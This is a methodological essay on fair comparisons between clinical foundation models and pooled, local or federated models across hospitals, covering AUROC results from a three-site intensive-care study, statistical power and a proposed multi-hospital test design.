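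An older study used much of the design needed for a fair comparison. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) tested models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 at four UK hospital trusts. At each trust, they tested all the models on the same held-out patients. Neural networks from another trust had average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.915 when used unchanged and 0.870 to 0.925 after fine-tuning on local data. Local models scored 0.878 to 0.902.

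Surprisingly, the pooled model did worse than the unchanged outside models at three of the four trusts. One possible reason is that the team prepared each trust's test data without the scaling used in training. This simulates a hospital that receives a model without its preprocessing code, but a hospital that helped train a pooled model would normally have that code.

### Twelve outcomes at three health systems

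*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, from August 2026, comes closest to the missing comparison. It covers 122,251 adult intensive-care patients: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern and 34,495 from MIMIC. All stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours and entered intensive care during the first 24.

The models used the first day's records to predict 12 later events, such as death, mechanical ventilation and a dangerously high potassium level. For each event, the team left out patients who had already had it on the first day.

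The foundation model was a generative event model, a transformer pretrained to predict the next token, with a logistic-regression head for each outcome. For comparison, the team trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method, on counts of the same tokens, and trained a logistic regression on whether each token was present. None of the models had a site indicator. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 12 outcomes.

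| | Trained and tested at the same site | Trained at one site, tested at another | Trained on all three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Event model, one pass through the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

When the models were moved to another site, performance fell by 0.025 for the five-pass event model and by 0.079 for LightGBM. The study concludes that the event model's representations are "substantially more portable".

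### Which models had local outcomes

The two losses measure different things, because only the event model used outcomes from the new site. According to the methods section, the team fitted the task heads on each dataset's training patients and tested them on its test patients. Cotorra's *Transfer learning*, a guide to the team's training software, describes the same procedure for moving a model to a new hospital. By contrast, the results list each LightGBM model under the site that trained it, and the paper describes no refitting elsewhere.

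The results fit this reading. The one-pass event model pretrained at Northwestern had an AUROC of 0.770 at the University of Chicago, the same as the model pretrained at Chicago. This match would be unlikely if the Northwestern model's heads had also come from Northwestern.

Performance drops by 0.025 when the model is pretrained elsewhere and the hospital has thousands of its own labelled patients, and by 0.079 when the hospital uses another hospital's finished model with no local labels. A hospital that can fit local heads can also train its own LightGBM model, so it is fairer to compare local LightGBM, which scored 0.793, with the transferred event model with local heads, which scored 0.785. LightGBM also had the higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.345 versus 0.315).

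The next table breaks the fairer comparison down by outcome, starting with the most common, to show a pattern that the averages hide. The first AUROC column averages three local models, and the second averages all six transfers between sites.

| Outcome after the first day | Frequency | Local LightGBM | Transferred event model, local heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 28.0% | 0.853 | 0.814 |
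| Low blood pressure | 17.4% | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| Very high blood pressure | 16.5% | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Fast heart rate | 11.9% | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| Vasopressor treatment | 9.4% | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| Severe anaemia | 9.3% | 0.843 | 0.806 |
| Death | 8.1% | 0.922 | 0.885 |
| Continuous dialysis | 2.4% | 0.890 | 0.872 |
| High potassium | 1.5% | 0.699 | 0.751 |
| High sodium | 0.9% | 0.836 | 0.828 |
| Low potassium | 0.6% | 0.653 | 0.667 |
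| Low sodium | 0.2% | 0.685 | 0.714 |

LightGBM did better on nine outcomes, including the eight most common, by about 0.02 on average. The event model did better on three of the four rarest. Guo and colleagues found similar results in Toronto and Boston, and a task-specific baseline also did better in the Columbia test from *FoMoH* (2025).

LightGBM's 0.715 should be compared with the event model's score using heads from another site, but the study doesn't report that score. In Burkhart and colleagues' earlier test, a frozen Boston model with Boston heads lost 0.17 in mean AUROC when it moved to Chicago. That test used different outcomes and patients from the pandemic, so the loss in the newer study might be much smaller, but it would probably exceed 0.025.

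The event model has a clearer advantage when each site trains its own model. With the same patients and labels for both methods, the five-pass event model leads by 0.017 (0.810 to 0.793). This favours pretraining on a hospital's own records, which only a hospital with many patients can do. The study did not test continued pretraining of a transferred model, which performed nearly as well as local pretraining in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

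### Central and federated training

Training on all three sites added 0.006 to the five-pass event model's AUROC and 0.002 to LightGBM's. That left the pooled event model 0.021 ahead, but the methods differed in more than pretraining. The event model had separate heads for each site, while LightGBM had one set of trees for all sites and no site indicator. An indicator might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, because local LightGBM models, which can differ between sites in every respect, did no better than the pooled one.

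The team compared federated and central training using one-pass event models. Plain federated averaging scored 0.011 to 0.024 below central training, depending on the site. Adding momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next, reduced the shortfall to 0.010 to 0.019. FedAdam, which also adapts the size of each change, had a much larger shortfall of 0.132 to 0.168.

Models that each site trained alone had a mean AUROC of 0.787, and central training improved on this by only 0.013. Federated averaging came close to central training but scored slightly below local training, at 0.781 for plain averaging and 0.784 with momentum, so hospitals as large as these would have gained nothing from taking part in federated training.

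Smaller hospitals may have more to gain from using models from other sites. When the team limited the records for training a local event model, the models from other sites performed better with few local patients, and local models became competitive after roughly 3,000. That threshold varied by site and measure.

That figure is not a reliable guide for a hospital with few labelled patients. The graph shows the shared models as horizontal lines, so their heads presumably used all of the site's labels, even at the points where the local event model had only a few hundred patients. If the local model's heads also used all the labels, the graph shows how many records a hospital needs for pretraining, but if they did not, the shared models had the unfair advantage of more labels. The study also left LightGBM out of this experiment, although decision trees may learn faster from so few patients.

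### Equal labels and equal patients

A fair test gives every model the same number of local labels. The count should include labels used for tuning and calibration, since a hospital has to collect those too.

How researchers choose the labelled patients also matters. Half of the patients in Guo and colleagues' samples of 128 had the outcome, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about six cases if the outcome affects 5% of patients. Two studies can therefore both report results "with 128 labels" when one needed ten times as many patients to find enough cases. Random samples avoid this problem, and reporting the number of cases makes results for different outcomes easier to compare.

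All the models should also make predictions for the same test patients, from records covering the same period. ARMD-Predict compared Stanford-only and pooled models, but tested the two sets on different patients.

Researchers should change only one thing at a time. *CoM³eT* (2026), which describes a foundation model for medical images, compares federated with central fine-tuning across two German university hospitals and a public dataset. But the federated version started from an earlier release, whose pretraining had left out tasks based on one of the outcome labels. The difference in results therefore combines the effects of federation and the starting model.

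The method of adaptation can also vary. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a set of models for three-dimensional scans that partner institutions fine-tuned and tested independently. Pretraining helped throughout, but by different amounts, which the paper attributes partly to differences in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the models are useful in practice. But a comparison between hospitals needs a fixed adaptation procedure, or the effects of different engineers' choices will be mistaken for differences between the hospitals.

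### New hospitals and later patients

To test how a model works at a new hospital, researchers have to leave that hospital out of every step of building the model, including pretraining and the design of the tokens. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, the vocabulary and the cut-offs for test results came from MIMIC. Models transferred to MIMIC therefore used tokens designed for its data, an advantage they would not have at a hospital that joined later.

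Researchers should also report the results for every hospital they leave out. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues left out each of their four health systems in turn to compare training strategies, but kept only the results for Mass General Brigham, so readers can't tell how much the ranking of the strategies varies between systems.

Test patients should come from a later period than the training patients. A random split makes all the results look better, by about 0.04 in ARMD-Predict, and can also favour some models over others. A local model can learn patterns specific to its hospital in the training years, such as the effects of a temporary testing policy. With a random split, the test patients come from those same years, which gives the local model an advantage over a model from elsewhere.

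The three-site study may show this effect, because only MIMIC had a random split and performance fell most there when another site's model replaced the local one. LightGBM's performance fell by 0.104 at MIMIC, compared with 0.072 and 0.061 at the other two sites. The five-pass event model's fell by 0.036 at MIMIC, compared with 0.021 and 0.019. The split is only one possible reason, since MIMIC's records also contain fewer events and go back to 2008.

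### Results for each hospital

A single AUROC pooled across all hospitals can be too high when a model recognises the hospital, and it can be too low in a leave-one-hospital-out test. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts on MRI scans, trained a model on data from six centres and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each centre. The seven resulting models may produce scores on different scales, which can lower the pooled AUROC. Cao and colleagues' local models have the same problem.

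For one type of scan, the federated models' AUROC seemed to be 4 to 9 percentage points worse than the centrally trained model's when all patients were ranked together. When the AUROC was calculated within each centre and then averaged, the gap was 0.4 to 2.1 points. For another type of scan, recalibrating one federated model without any data from the left-out centre raised the combined AUROC from 62% to 78%. A recalibration that keeps each centre's patients in the same order would not change the AUROC within that centre.

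Tests also need to measure calibration at each hospital. The three-site study reports only ranking metrics. Local heads learn the local outcome rate, so the event model's predicted risks were probably about right on average, while those of a LightGBM model from elsewhere might have been far off. A fairer comparison would use a pooled model recalibrated with the same local labels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure of calibration at small hospitals because chance alone makes it greater than zero. With ten groups of 100 patients and a true risk near 5%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.017. The calibration intercept and slope, with confidence intervals, show whether a calibration error is larger than chance would produce.

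### What one hospital can show

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, and finds an AUROC of 0.80. A standard approximation for its standard error (SE) is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m·n).

Here A is the AUROC, m is the number of patients with the outcome and n is the number without it. Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.80, m = 50 and n = 950, the standard error is 0.038, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.87. Adding 10,000 patients without the outcome would barely narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 50 who had it.

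A gain of 0.006, like the event model's gain from central training, is far too small to detect here. If the hospital tested two models on separate groups of 1,000 patients, the standard error of the difference would be 0.054.

Testing both models on the same patients helps a great deal. If the sample happens to include several patients who are hard to classify, both AUROCs will fall, and much of the error cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference becomes

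SE · √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between the errors in the two AUROCs. In practice, researchers can draw random samples of the test patients with replacement, calculate both AUROCs on each sample and see how much the difference varies.

The next table shows the effect of pairing. The last column is the number of test patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.006 if 5% of patients have the outcome.

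| Test patients | SE of the difference with 1,000 patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each model | 0.054 | 630,000 per model |
| The same, r = 0.90 | 0.017 | 63,000 |
| The same, r = 0.95 | 0.012 | 32,000 |

Pairing reduces the number of patients needed tenfold or more, but a single hospital would still need tens of thousands. A gain of 0.03 is a more realistic target, and with r = 0.90, detecting it would take about 2,500 patients, including 125 with the outcome. Decision trees and a transformer may agree less than two versions of one model, which usually make similar errors. That would lower r and increase the number of patients needed.

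Published results often have this problem. At the smallest trust in Yang and colleagues' study, which had 1,177 patients in all, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.925, with an interval from 0.829 to 1.000. The *CoM³eT* comparison found federated and central fine-tuning equivalent, but its test ruled out only differences of 0.05 or more.

Results for rare outcomes are just as uncertain in large studies. If low sodium was as common at the University of Chicago as in the three-site study overall, the test data there contained about nine cases. On those data, the event model pretrained at Northwestern had an AUROC of 0.859 for low sodium after one pass through the training data and 0.739 after five. That drop may well be due to chance, yet low sodium counts as much as ventilation in the 12-outcome average.

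Data from more patients at the same hospitals can't show whether a gain will hold at other hospitals. Central training improved the five-pass event model by 0.004, 0.009 and 0.003 at the three sites. If these sites were a random sample of hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would be about −0.003 to 0.013, which includes zero.

A model's score also varies from one training run to the next. In the study of seven intensive-care datasets, the researchers trained each model five times, with different starting weights and a different split of the patients. Across these runs, the pooled text model's AUROC on a single dataset typically had a standard deviation of 0.009 or 0.010, so one run per model is not enough to establish a gain of 0.006.

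### Choosing a model before the test

Chance differences also make it risky to choose a model by its results at the test hospital. Suppose researchers test five equally good versions on the 1,000 patients in the example, with r = 0.90, and report the best. Its AUROC will be too high by about 0.014 on average, more than twice the gain they are looking for. The error grows with the number of versions tested, and foundation models offer many choices of depth, learning rate and stopping point.

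Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge two such problems in ARMD-Predict. They chose among the pooled strategies partly by AUROC at Mass General Brigham, the external test hospital. They also fitted several calibration curves on validation data, then kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data. Their reported median ECE of 0.006 for the pooled models is therefore optimistic.

Researchers can avoid this by first trying out the settings on the training hospitals. They treat each training hospital in turn as the new one, test the settings there, and choose the final settings before looking at the test hospital's outcomes.

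### A test of both approaches

A full comparison needs at least six models. The table shows how each would use local labels at a hospital that supplied none of the shared training data.

| Model | No local labels | 128, 1,000 or 3,000 local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Cannot run | Trained on the local labels alone |
| Pooled | Trained on the other hospitals | Retrained with the labelled local patients added |
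| Pooled with site indicator | Averages its predictions over the known hospitals' indicators | Retrained with the labelled local patients and a column for their hospital |
| Pooled and recalibrated | Same as the pooled model | Intercept fitted locally, and the slope too with 3,000 labels |
| Foundation model, frozen | Head fitted at the other hospitals | Head fitted on the local labels |
| Foundation model, further pretrained | Pretraining continued on unlabelled local records, then a head fitted at the other hospitals | The same pretraining, then a head fitted on the local labels |

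The foundation model should be pretrained on data from the same hospitals as the pooled model. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from the records instead of the method. Testing a public model with a larger pretraining set would also be useful, since many hospitals would use one, but that comparison would not isolate the effect of the method.

With a 5% outcome rate, random samples of 128, 1,000 and 3,000 patients contain about 6, 50 and 150 cases. Results with six cases depend heavily on which patients are in the sample, so researchers should draw the smaller samples perhaps 20 times and average the results. Every model should get the same samples. The two retrained pooled models also learn from hundreds of thousands of other patients, so a few local patients could have little effect. Researchers should give the local patients extra weight and choose how much during the rehearsals.

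With 128 or more labels, the pooled models still have an advantage because they learn from other hospitals' outcomes, while the foundation model's heads use only local ones. This is a real difference between the approaches, and researchers can measure its effect by fitting a second set of heads that start from the other hospitals' weights and are then adjusted to the local data.

Researchers should specify the main comparison in advance. The most useful comparison is probably between the recalibrated pooled model and the frozen foundation model with 1,000 labels, because many hospitals could carry out either approach. Comparing the two retrained pooled models isolates the effect of the site indicator, and comparing the two foundation models shows what continued pretraining adds. The researchers should also state how many unlabelled records continued pretraining used, since it may require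 data from far more patients than fitting a head does.

Twenty hospitals, each with 2,500 later patients for testing, would be a reasonable minimum. Pretraining a foundation model 20 times may cost too much, but researchers could leave out four hospitals at a time and pretrain only five times. Cao and colleagues' network of 31 hospitals is large enough for this, if it can supply full event histories.

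The smallest difference such a test could detect depends on how much the result varies between hospitals. For ventilation in the three-site study, the transferred event model was behind local LightGBM by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.07, which gives a standard deviation of nearly 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.025 and r = 0.90, a test at 20 hospitals would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.018 for a single outcome. Detecting a difference of 0.006 would take well over 100 hospitals of the same size.
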